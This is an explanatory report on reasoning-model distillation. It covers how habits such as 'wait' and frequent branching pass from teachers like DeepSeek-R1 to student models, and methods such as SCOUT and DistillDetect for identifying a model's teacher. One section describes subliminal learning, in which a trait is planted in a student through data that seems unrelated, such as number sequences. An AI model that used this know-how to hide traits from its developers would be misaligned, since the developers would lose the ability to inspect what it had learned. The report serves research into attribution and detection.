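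Words such as "Perhaps" are partly style and partly substance. "Perhaps" often introduces a new approach, so a student model that learns when its teacher writes the word also learns when its teacher switches approaches.

### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek's distilled models are a good example of this process because DeepSeek gave them no other training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned six open models on 804,745 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, and each model went through the full set two or three times. Roughly 600,000 examples contained reasoning about mathematics, code, science or logic. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual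 questions.

If one of these students has a habit that its starting model lacked, the habit almost certainly came from the examples, although reward may have produced it in the teacher.

The students' reasoning examples came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, not from the R1 that DeepSeek released. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general assistant model, supplied many of the other examples. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each reasoning question, kept only the correct ones, and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. If R1 has a habit that its students lack, one of these filters may have removed it.

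Some of R1's habits began as editorial decisions. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its traces or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek wanted this because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results before DeepSeek used them to start R1's training. DeepSeek attributes the vividness of R1's reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A Llama model trained on R1's traces may therefore reason as "I" because of DeepSeek's annotators, without any influence from Llama's own habits or a reward for correct answers.

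*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three of the Qwen students differ internally from the models they started from. It uses a tool that finds recurring patterns of internal activity, called features, in two models at once and measures how strongly each model uses them. Most features were common to the student and its starting model. A few belonged almost entirely to the student, including one that was active where the student's output expressed doubt about its reasoning, often around the word "wait".

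When Baek and Tegmark switched off features linked to words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", the students became much less likely to write those words, while the original models hardly changed. This is partly because the researchers had picked features that were stronger in the students. They also amplified a self-reflection feature in one student and asked it for the next number after 1, 2, 3. Its response grew from 289 words to 970, and it rechecked the answer repeatedly. The students seem to have learned some of the process of reconsidering along with the word "wait", so the word is probably not just a verbal habit in distilled models.

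### The same problems with two different teachers

The strongest evidence that students copy a teacher's way of reasoning comes from the main experiment by Li and colleagues. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two teachers, R1-0528 (a later version of DeepSeek-R1) and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), and kept only the traces that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned four open models separately on each teacher's traces. The problems were the same and all the answers were correct, so any difference between the two copies of a student must come from how the teachers reasoned and wrote.

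To compare the teachers, Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label each step in a sample of traces as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the previous step, verifying a result or backtracking. Human experts checked 200 steps and agreed with 92.5% of the labels. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 often suggests several approaches in a row without following any of them up. After one proposal, it went straight on to another with a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for gpt-oss.

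The students differed in the same direction as their teachers. Li and colleagues report that the Qwen3-8B student taught by R1 was 12% more likely than the one taught by gpt-oss to follow a proposal with another proposal. If they mean percentage points, a little under two-thirds of the 19-point gap between the teachers passed to the students. If they mean a relative increase, the share was much smaller. They give this comparison for only one of the four student models, and only on mathematics. They also don't report how often Qwen3-8B did this before training, so it isn't clear which teacher's traces changed it more.

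R1's style of reasoning seems to have hurt the students. All four scored higher on average after training on gpt-oss's traces than after training on R1's. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 62.7% with gpt-oss's traces and 57.4% with R1's, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% and 29.5%. Frequent branching is probably part of the reason. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the half of R1's traces with the smallest share of steps containing words like "Alternatively", its average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%.

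A student can therefore inherit a habit that makes it worse at its task. When models share such a habit, it is unlikely to have come from rewarding correct answers. The filtering experiment also suggests that a developer can weaken a habit without meaning to hide anything. A developer that removes rambling traces to improve its scores will probably get a student that resembles its teacher less.

### Tracing each sentence to its source

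A student might follow its teacher on problems like those in its training data but return to its old habits on new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* by tracing the source of each sentence in distilled students' answers to new problems.

Their method compares the distilled student with its teacher and with the original model from before distillation. All three models read the text that the distilled student wrote, and each gives every sentence a probability. The probability of a sentence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, so that long sentences don't score lower merely for being long. Liu and colleagues then sort the sentences in this order:

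- A shared sentence has about the same probability under all three models, with no two of them more than 0.1 apart.
- A teacher sentence is clearly more likely under the teacher than under the original model. The required gap was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and the test.
- A student sentence is clearly more likely under the original model than under the teacher.
- A boosted sentence is about equally likely under the teacher and the original model, but distillation has changed its probability, usually by raising it.

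Suppose the distilled student writes "Let me check that again" with probability 0.7. If the teacher gives the sentence 0.6 and the original model gives it 0.2, it is a teacher sentence. If the original model instead gives it 0.55, it is a boosted sentence, because the original model was already about as likely as the teacher to write it.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three open distilled models, including DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. On new problems in mathematics and science, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, so the students had mostly not gone back to their old habits. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of a trace, where the models analysed the question and planned their work. In the 7B student, they also dominated after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the longest text its original model could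 handle. Liu and colleagues suggest that beyond that length the student had only its teacher's patterns to follow.

Boosted sentences contained more rechecking and more changes of direction than shared or student sentences did, so distillation seems to have strengthened tendencies that the original models already had. Even if a student's original model had a habit, the teacher's traces could be the reason the student now shows it ten times as often. To trace a quirk's origin, researchers therefore need to compare its rate before and after distillation, as well as check whether the original model had it.

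The method can also help to tell a real teacher from a false one. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a Qwen student that had learned from R1, this time with gpt-oss-120b in the teacher's place. Teacher sentences became the smallest category, and student sentences became relatively common. However, they tested only one false teacher, and the method requires each candidate teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. Anyone can calculate these for a model with published weights, but closed developers generally don't provide them.

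### Traces written to imitate a style

A student can also pick up the style of a reasoning model without training on that model's text. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied 17,000 successful reasoning traces and found that 96% used at least three of four kinds of turning phrase, such as "Wait" or "What if". They then prompted GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, to solve problems in that style. They gave it a list of phrases to use, including "Let me double-check", and told it to backtrack as much as possible.

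Lippmann and Yang fine-tuned three open models on about 18,000 of these imitation traces and, separately, on the same number of real traces from R1. They also trained them on imitation traces altered to end in a wrong answer, and on R1's questions and answers without the traces. The table shows each student's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
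|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Traces from R1 | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's imitation traces | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| Imitation traces with wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |

The imitation traces worked nearly as well as R1's for the two smaller models. Even training on traces with wrong answers was better than no training. Most of the reasoning in those traces was still correct up to the final answer, so Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone makes a model better at mathematics. The students that learned from either kind of trace also wrote much longer responses than before. Lippmann and Yang measured the length of the students' traces but not how often they used the listed phrases, so the evidence that the phrases themselves transferred is only indirect.

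The experiment still shows how the source of a model's phrases can be misidentified. If a student trained on GPT-4o's imitation traces starts writing "Let me double-check", the phrase comes from the two researchers who put it in the prompt. The student would seem to have learned from a reasoning model, although no reasoning model wrote any of its training text. Two developers who used the same published prompt with different teachers could also produce models that use the same phrases.

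### How easily old habits return

A model can copy habits as shallow as formatting. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on answers that the small model Llama-8B had written to everyday chat requests. Qwen models normally format their mathematical reasoning heavily, with headings and typeset formulas. After the training they stopped, and their scores on hard mathematics problems fell, although the training data contained hardly any mathematics. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered Qwen models' scores, so imitating a weaker model doesn't fully explain the drop.

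The researchers attribute the students' drop in accuracy to reasoning in an unfamiliar style. A little more training on chat answers that the Qwen models had written before the experiment usually restored most of the lost accuracy. Starting a response with some of the original model's own text also helped. In another test, the students were trained on Llama's answers under one prompt label and on ordinary examples under another. Their accuracy fell only under the first label, so the same model could have both ways of working and switch between them.

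These experiments mostly measured accuracy, so the return of the old style is partly an inference. They also seem to conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that distilled students keep following their teachers on new problems. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. DeepSeek's students trained on hundreds of thousands of long reasoning traces on the same sort of problems as the tests, while the Qwen models in the chat experiments learned a new style from short answers that had little to do with mathematics.

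Researchers looking for an inherited quirk should test a model in several settings, because a habit learned from a teacher's programming sessions may appear when the model writes code but not when it chats. The instructions that a company adds to its own chat product could also affect the model's style. The absence of a habit in one setting is therefore only weak evidence that the model never learned it.

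### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model prompted to prefer cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. A developer could read every training example without finding any sign of the preference.

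*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make a trait more likely. According to the paper, the teacher's trait acts like a steering vector that slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including the numbers it generates, and a student that learns to predict those numbers ends up with something like the same vector. If so, a trait that no steering vector can bring out shouldn't transfer, which is roughly what the researchers found. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed to make the model favour those animals, and students didn't learn to favour them either.

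The explanation also accounts for why a shared base model matters. Two models with the same base have more similar internal patterns than models with different bases, so a small change in one model's output can correspond to the same change inside the other. For each of ten traits, the researchers checked whether a model's steering vector helped it predict text from a model that had the trait. The vectors helped more reliably with text from the same model than with text from a different one.

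Researchers have not settled whether subliminal learning can cross between model families. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reviews the research and notes that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed. Other researchers have since passed a trait between different architectures using ordinary prose, and they suggest that the earlier attempts failed partly because they used number sequences. However, prose results are harder to interpret because prose can express a preference openly. If a few cheerful remarks about cats remain in the training data, the student may be learning from them in the ordinary way.

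The effect is also fragile. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites an argument that it is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that transfer depends on the model, the training procedure and the task that produced the text, and that more training data didn't always strengthen it. Traits can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for different colours and found that students could end up preferring a colour other than their teacher's, and that the colours fell into clusters.

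Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for a quirk shared by models from unrelated families, such as Claude and Qwen. It is more plausible for models with a common base, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student. A preference could in principle pass between them through text that never mentions it, and removing the preference from the training examples might not stop it. But most of the evidence concerns simple preferences that researchers planted, which are very different from a habit like rechecking sums. If the suspected student's weights are public, a method from Amjith and colleagues may help. It examines the weights of a single trained model, and it identified the hidden trait of nearly every student they tested.

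### What full traces, answers and summaries can carry

In ordinary copying, a student can pick up a habit only if it is visible in the text the student trains on. Anyone can collect full traces from open models such as R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Developers of closed models mostly hide the raw traces and show users the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. A developer that wants more may ask the closed model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. The table shows which quirks each kind of text could plausibly pass on.

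| Quirk | Full traces | Answers only | Summaries or reconstructed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase that opens the trace | Yes | No, unless answers use it too | Only if the rewritten text keeps it |
| Interruptions such as "wait" and "hmm" | Yes | Rarely | Mostly lost |
| Rechecking a result | Yes | Only checks that appear in the answer | Weakly |
| Proposing several approaches in a row | Yes | Rarely | Mostly lost |
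| Preferred method for a type of problem | Yes | Yes, if the answer shows its steps | Yes |
| Layout, caveats and favourite metaphors in answers | Only if the data include the answers | Yes | Only if the data include the answers |

A model's answers can differ greatly in style from its traces. *DeepSeek-R1* prints one of the training examples, a mathematics problem, in full. The trace uses "I" and is full of remarks like "Hmm" and "Wait", while the answer uses "we" and reads like a textbook. The difference is partly deliberate. When DeepSeek prepared the examples that began R1's training, it told DeepSeek-V3 to write the solutions concisely and without colloquial language. A student trained only on such answers would have little chance to learn the style of R1's traces.

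The experiments with answers alone support the same conclusion. When Lippmann and Yang trained students only on answers, the students improved only a little and didn't learn to write long traces. In the chat experiments with Llama-8B's answers, the researchers also trained Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off, then tested them with it on. These models lost much less accuracy than the others had, probably because the training didn't change the style of their traces.

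There is less evidence on summaries and reconstructed reasoning, but there are good reasons to expect them to lose many of the teacher's habits. A summary keeps the steps that led to the answer and drops most of the hesitation and dead ends. If a separate model writes the summaries, its wording will replace some of the teacher's, and a student may pick up the summariser's common phrases instead. When DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces, it changed even the pronouns.

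Reconstructed reasoning starts from a finished answer, so the model writing it is less likely to make mistakes and backtrack. This may be one reason Kimi K3, which had seen the right answers in advance, backtracked so little in the traces that Aneesh and colleagues used.

A researcher can use these differences to rule explanations in or out. If Claude and another company's model share an unusual way of ending their answers, anyone with access to Claude's answers could have copied it. If they share an odd phrase that appears only in their traces, the other company would have needed Claude's raw traces or something very close to them. This is plausible, since Anthropic alleges that several companies extracted traces from Claude, but the researcher should first check whether the phrase also appears in the traces of R1 or another open model, because both companies' models could have picked it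 up there.

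## Recognising a teacher in a student's text, even after further training

If nobody has admitted to training on another developer's model, the best remaining evidence is often the student's writing. Several attribution methods compare that writing with text from models that might have been the teacher. Which method an investigator can use depends mostly on what they have access to.

| What the investigator has | What they can compare | Main weakness |
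|---|---|---|
| A modest number of answers from each model | Fixed phrases | A prompt can remove or add a phrase |
| A few hundred answers from each model | Patterns of grammar | Close relatives of the teacher look alike |
| The student's token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint | How much more likely the candidates' text has become | The checkpoint must predate the distillation |
| Control of the teacher before anyone collects its text | A fingerprint planted in the text | Only the teacher's developer can do it |

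### Fixed phrases

The easiest method is to find a phrase that a candidate teacher uses often and count it in the student's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* gives counts for three such phrases, and Jang and colleagues give counts for two more. Each count covers 200 answers to mathematics problems from the same public collection.

| Model | Marker | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
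| Llama-3.3-70B | Headings of the form "Step 1", "Step 2" | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | "I hope it is correct" | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | The same opening sentence | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Let's solve this step by step" | 33% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | "I've got this problem" | 17.5% |

A student can't use a phrase more often than its teacher unless something else made the phrase more common. If a student had copied QwQ-32B-Preview's phrase at exactly the original rate, an investigator who read ten of the student's answers would still have about a 15% chance of never seeing it.

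A missing phrase is also weak evidence because prompts can suppress it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* notes this risk, citing earlier work in which a customised prompt changed the style of a Llama model's answers. If a developer asks Llama for answers in its own layout, the training data it collects will lack the "Step" headings, and its student won't learn them from that data. The presence of a phrase can mislead too, as with the GPT-4o traces that Lippmann and Yang produced by prompting for a list of stock phrases. Phrase counts are a good way to identify a possible teacher, but confirming the match requires a method that doesn't depend on one phrase.

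### Patterns of grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that comparing a student's text with each candidate teacher's, in wording and meaning, identified the true teacher barely better than chance. They had fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, on text from one of five teachers: two Llama models, two from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma family. They also measured how well each candidate predicted the student's text, on the theory that a teacher should predict its own student's text well, but this failed too. In one test, Gemma predicted its own student's summaries much less accurately than the other candidates did.

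Sentence structure worked better. A part-of-speech tag records a word's grammatical role, so "let me check" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by the 50 most common sequences of four tags in their text. When applied to the students' text, it identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used the words themselves was right 44% to 68% of the time and did slightly better than the tag classifier on one of the seven tasks.

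Tags probably help because they don't depend on the subject of the text. Two answers about vases of flowers share many words no matter which model wrote them, but one model may habitually write "let me" while another writes commands without a subject. But 60% accuracy is still far too low to accuse anyone, and the classifier always picks one of the five candidates, even if the true teacher isn't among them.

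### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

An investigator with access to a model's token probabilities can do much better, provided an earlier version of the model is also available. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, called DistillDetect, dates from July 2026. It gives each candidate a set of questions and measures the average loss per token on its answers under two models, the student and the earlier checkpoint:

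score = checkpoint's loss on the candidate's text − student's loss on the same text

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. Suppose the student's loss on candidate A's text is 0.9 and the checkpoint's was 1.4, while for candidate B the figures are 0.7 and 0.8. Comparing only the student's losses would pick B, but B's text was already easy for the checkpoint to predict. The student's later training lowered the loss by 0.5 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's. These drops are the scores, and training on A's text would explain why A's is higher.

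The subtraction greatly improves accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on answers from one of three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. The student's loss alone never identified the right teacher when that teacher was gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-8B. With the subtraction, DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In one series of checkpoints, it already did so after 32 training examples. It also correctly identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models trained on R1's traces.

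Unlike the sentence-tracing method of Liu and colleagues, DistillDetect doesn't need the candidates' probabilities, so a closed model such as Claude can be a candidate. But it needs the kind of text that the student learned from. When the researchers gave it R1's final answers without the traces, it was wrong about all seven models. This is a serious problem for closed reasoning models, because if the true teacher's developer hides its traces and another candidate's developer publishes them, DistillDetect may well name the wrong candidate.

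DistillDetect is also less accurate with unusual prompts. When the researchers collected Llama's answers with a customised prompt, it identified the right teacher for two of four students. Showing each candidate a few examples of the student's writing first, so that the candidate would answer in a similar style, raised this to three.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder than ranking them. DistillDetect requires the best candidate to beat the second-best by a minimum margin, and the right minimum depends on the teacher. Its decisions were correct 83% of the time for new students of teachers it had been calibrated on, and 61% of the time for students of other teachers. Students of Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, gave such a faint signal that DistillDetect confirmed the teacher for only one of seven.

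The researchers also tested three models whose training is disputed or unknown. When they used QwQ-32B-Preview as the earlier checkpoint, R1 ranked clearly first as the likely teacher of QwQ-32B. This is chronologically possible, since R1 came out after Alibaba released the preview in November 2024 and before it released QwQ-32B in March 2025. If R1 was a teacher, a habit common to QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student could come from R1's text as well as from their shared base model.

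For R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top among the possible teachers, and a second test pointed to o1. OpenAI's o1 uses characters outside the basic set of letters and symbols more often than other models. The researchers replaced each such character in o1's answers with a plain code and measured how much the student's advantage over its checkpoint shrank. It shrank by 0.937 for R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1's text. It barely changed for most models that hadn't learned from o1, although the drop reached 0.037 for one Gemma model.

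This figure is suspiciously large. It is more than twelve times the figure for students trained only on o1, so something else must contribute. The most likely explanation is the choice of checkpoint. R1 was compared with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model, and is presumably better at mathematical symbols for many reasons. The checkpoint certainly affects the result, since the figure for gpt-oss-120b was 0.83 against GPT-2 XL but 0.32 against a smaller model in its own family, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation and helped to fund the work. The result makes o1 a somewhat more plausible source of R1's habits, but a comparison with one unsuitable checkpoint can't establish whether it was.

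### Text alone

Often there is no suitable checkpoint, or the developer gives outsiders only text. Jang and colleagues designed a method called SCOUT for these cases and published it in September 2026. It returns to grammatical tags but uses them more carefully than a classifier of single answers does.

1. The investigator puts the same questions, usually 200, to the student and to every candidate, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
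2. Software tags the words and punctuation marks and counts every run of three, four or five tags. Averaging a candidate's counts over all the questions gives its profile.
3. SCOUT removes the patterns that all candidates use at similar rates. For each pattern it divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their mean, then drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest results.
4. It measures the cosine distance between each of the student's answers and each profile, and averages over the questions.
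5. It compares that distance with the distances from the other candidates' answers to the same profile.
6. It names the candidate with the lowest standardised score, or abstains if the runner-up is too close.

Cosine distance compares the proportions of the patterns, not their total number, so a long answer can match a short one. With just two patterns, if the student used them 3 and 4 times and a candidate's profile is 4 and 3, the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. For a candidate whose profile is 0 and 5, the cosine is 20/25 and the distance is 0.20.

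The fifth step corrects for candidates whose writing is close to everybody's:

standardised score = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

The spread is a standard deviation. In this invented example, the pool has ten candidates and the table shows the three closest to the student.

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' distance | Spread | Standardised score |
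|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

The student is closest to A, but so is nearly every other model, because A writes in a generic way. The student is much closer to B than other models are. It also looks closer to C than expected, but distances to C vary so much that this is weak evidence. SCOUT would rank B first, 0.90 ahead of C. It would accept B if the required margin were 0.5 and abstain if it were 1. In practice, the investigator sets the margin using students whose teachers are known.

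Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had built from DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Ten of the twelve had gone through various kinds of reinforcement learning without any new text from R1. SCOUT correctly identified R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, on two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of ordinary chat requests. DistillDetect, with the right checkpoint, did equally well on mathematics but identified R1 for none of the twelve on one chat set and four on the other.

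SCOUT also attributed neither of the two pre-distillation Qwen base models to R1. It had no option to abstain in this test, so it attributed each to another candidate. The result shows that R1's mark was absent before distillation, but not that SCOUT can recognise a model with no teacher in the pool.

In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned two groups of 19 small models, one on mathematics and one on chat, with a known teacher for each. When the pool of candidates included the teacher, SCOUT confirmed it for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the chat students. With the teacher removed, it accepted no wrong candidate in either group or in a third group of 21 larger students.

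SCOUT's lack of false acceptances depends on the filter in the third step. When the filter dropped 25% of the patterns, SCOUT falsely accepted a teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students, and for all 19 when the researchers set the margin without examples from the student's teacher. Only filters of 10% and 15% gave no false acceptances in any of the three groups. The researchers used 15% throughout, but nobody knows whether 10% to 15% would suit a different set of candidates, so an investigator should try several settings and distrust a verdict that changes with them.

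Sampling settings and length don't explain the results. When the researchers made all the teachers write with the same sampling settings, each of the 19 mathematics students still moved most towards its own teacher. Measures of length alone failed to identify some of the teachers.

On a single question, SCOUT ranked R1 first only 71% to 85% of the time, so one answer is not enough to identify the teacher reliably. The last 500 characters of an answer carried a little over a third as much signal as the first 500, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that students follow their teachers most closely near the start of a trace.

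### The teacher's mark through later training

Before releasing a distilled model, developers usually give it preference training (which pushes it towards the better of two answers), reinforcement learning, or both. If these stages erased the features that a student's text shares with its teacher's, most finished models could not be traced to their teachers.

Jang and colleagues examined thirteen public training histories, for which developers had released checkpoints from before distillation, after it, and after each later stage.

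| Teacher | Students | Training after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | Preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skywork-OR1 32B, AceReason 14B | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4o | OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B, OLMoE | Preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 7B | Reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, more reinforcement learning |
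| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 32B | Preference training |
| GLM-4.6 | DeepDive 4B and 30B | Reinforcement learning |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Merlinite 7B | Reinforcement learning from a model's judgements |

For each checkpoint, the researchers calculated how much better the known teacher's standardised score was than the other candidates' average. They then subtracted the same figure for the pre-distillation checkpoint. A positive result means the model's grammar has moved towards its teacher's more than towards the other candidates'.

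On both sets of mathematics questions, the result was positive right after distillation in all thirteen histories and at all 21 later checkpoints, for a total of 68 positive results out of 68. It was also positive for the twelve descendants of DeepSeek's students, including one that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning, and for Dream-7B, a model that refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Dream's developers had trained it on text from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it kept traces of both through four different kinds of further training.

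For anyone studying a finished reasoning model, the most useful finding is that a student's sentences still lean towards its teacher's after a great deal of reinforcement learning. This is probably because rewarding correct answers does little to change a model's grammar, and rewarding a good attempt also reinforces the teacher's sentence patterns in it.

Two of the training histories are less clean than the rest. Sky-T1 7B trained on more text from QwQ-32B-Preview between its two rounds of reinforcement learning, which would have renewed the teacher's influence on its writing. OLMo 3's base models had already trained on some reasoning traces, so "before distillation" isn't quite accurate for them.

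The teacher's mark can also weaken while remaining detectable. Of the twelve descendants, seven leaned further towards R1 than DeepSeek's own student did on one set of questions, but only three did on the other. The thirteen training histories all involve open models of at most 32 billion parameters answering mathematics questions, so the results may not apply to a large commercial model after far more reinforcement learning.

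SCOUT adds up a very large number of small syntactic patterns, whereas a quirk is usually one specific habit, so a student could lose any particular phrase and still match its teacher. Inkling's traces lost much of their grammatical filler during reinforcement learning, while OLMo-3's use of "wait" more than doubled. Whether a quirk survives presumably depends on whether training rewards it, penalises it or does neither. The case for survival is strongest for an arbitrary habit of phrasing, which resembles the patterns SCOUT measures. It is weaker for a useful habit such as rechecking sums, because reward can act on it directly.

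If a student's syntax still matches a teacher's after reinforcement learning, that is good evidence that the student learned from the teacher's text or from very similar text. It doesn't show that the student got any particular quirk from that text.

### Wrong and missing answers

Attribution is least reliable when the candidate teachers are closely related. Jang and colleagues took seven models trained on R1's traces, all of which SCOUT had correctly attributed to R1, and retested each with the other six added as candidate teachers. SCOUT then attributed only one of the seven to R1. DistillDetect still attributed six to R1, because it had access to checkpoints from before the distillation. So an investigator with only text can often tell that a student learned from R1 or a model descended from it, but not which.

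For *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from twelve reasoning models. They grouped sentences by their first three words into seven kinds of reasoning move, such as backtracking or stating a constraint. A classifier that used the order and frequency of these moves, along with the opening phrases themselves, identified the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. It most often confused two of DeepSeek's students, mistaking traces from the R1-distilled Llama for the R1-distilled Qwen 41% of the time, and the reverse 29% of the time. These two were trained on R1's text but have different base models, so the text seems to have affected their reasoning style more than the base model did.

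All twelve models used all seven moves, so the classifier had to rely on how often each model used them, in what order and in which words.

Students can still be told apart from their teachers, however. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish three teachers from their students using single responses. The classifiers were right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator should expect a student to resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models, but shouldn't require a perfect match.

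Modarres and colleagues also tested how much editing hides a model's identity. Their classifier identified which of eight unrelated models had written a response for 81% of unedited responses. After another model paraphrased each response and the researchers stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right for 56%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A developer that paraphrases a teacher's text before training on it might therefore leave some traces of the teacher. But the researchers edited only the text given to the classifier and did not train a student on paraphrased text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* leaves open whether DistillDetect would identify the original author or the paraphrasing model.

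The true teacher may also be missing from the pool of candidates. SCOUT can abstain, but the researchers tested this only on students that had just been fine-tuned. In the tests on models with later training, R1 was always among the candidates and SCOUT could not abstain. SCOUT's standardisation corrects for a candidate that is close to every model, but not for a special closeness between one student and one candidate, which a shared base model may produce.

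DistillDetect can fail if the earlier checkpoint comes from after the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models as the earlier checkpoints for the twelve descendants, the method attributed only 3 of the 12 to R1 on mathematics questions. Both the descendant and the checkpoint had already learned R1's style, so subtracting one loss from the other removed the evidence of it. This mistake is easy to make because a developer may call a model a "base" when it has already been trained on another model's text.

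The original teacher is hardest to recognise when a student is later fine-tuned on a second teacher. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and fine-tuned them on 800 answers from another, in 36 combinations. After 40 of these answers (5%), SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of the 36 cases, and from 25% onwards it did so in every case. When the further fine-tuning used the original teacher again, SCOUT's result never changed.

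The first teacher's mark faded during the second round of training, rather than only being masked by the second teacher's. In another 18 cases, the researchers removed the second teacher from the pool to see whether SCOUT would name the first instead. It did so every time after 2% of the second round and 15 times after 5%. By the end of the round, after 1,000 answers, it named the first teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

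There is a mathematical limit behind this. Suppose an investigator must decide between two equally likely training histories using text alone. The best possible accuracy is

(1 + d) / 2

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of text, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At d = 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time, however clever it is. The experiments don't prove that later fine-tuning makes d that small, and some future method might recover more than SCOUT did. But a failure to find a teacher clearly doesn't show that a model never had one.

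If a student picked up a quirk from one model and then trained on another's text, the student's grammar may point strongly to the second model even though the quirk came from the first. An investigator who can get checkpoints saved between the two rounds of training should test those as well as the finished model.

### Fingerprints planted on purpose

A teacher's developer can avoid much of this guesswork by hiding a pattern in the model's text before anyone copies it. In one well-known design, a function of a secret key and the last few tokens marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each new token, and the teacher becomes slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers won't notice, but a student that trains on enough of this text learns a weaker form of the same preference.

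To test a student, the developer gives it many contexts and measures its average probability of choosing a green token. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give an upper limit on how often chance would produce a result at least this high:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of contexts, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g is the student's average, which must be above γ. If half the vocabulary is green and a student chooses green tokens 53% of the time, p is about 0.027 over 2,000 contexts and about 0.0001 over 5,000.

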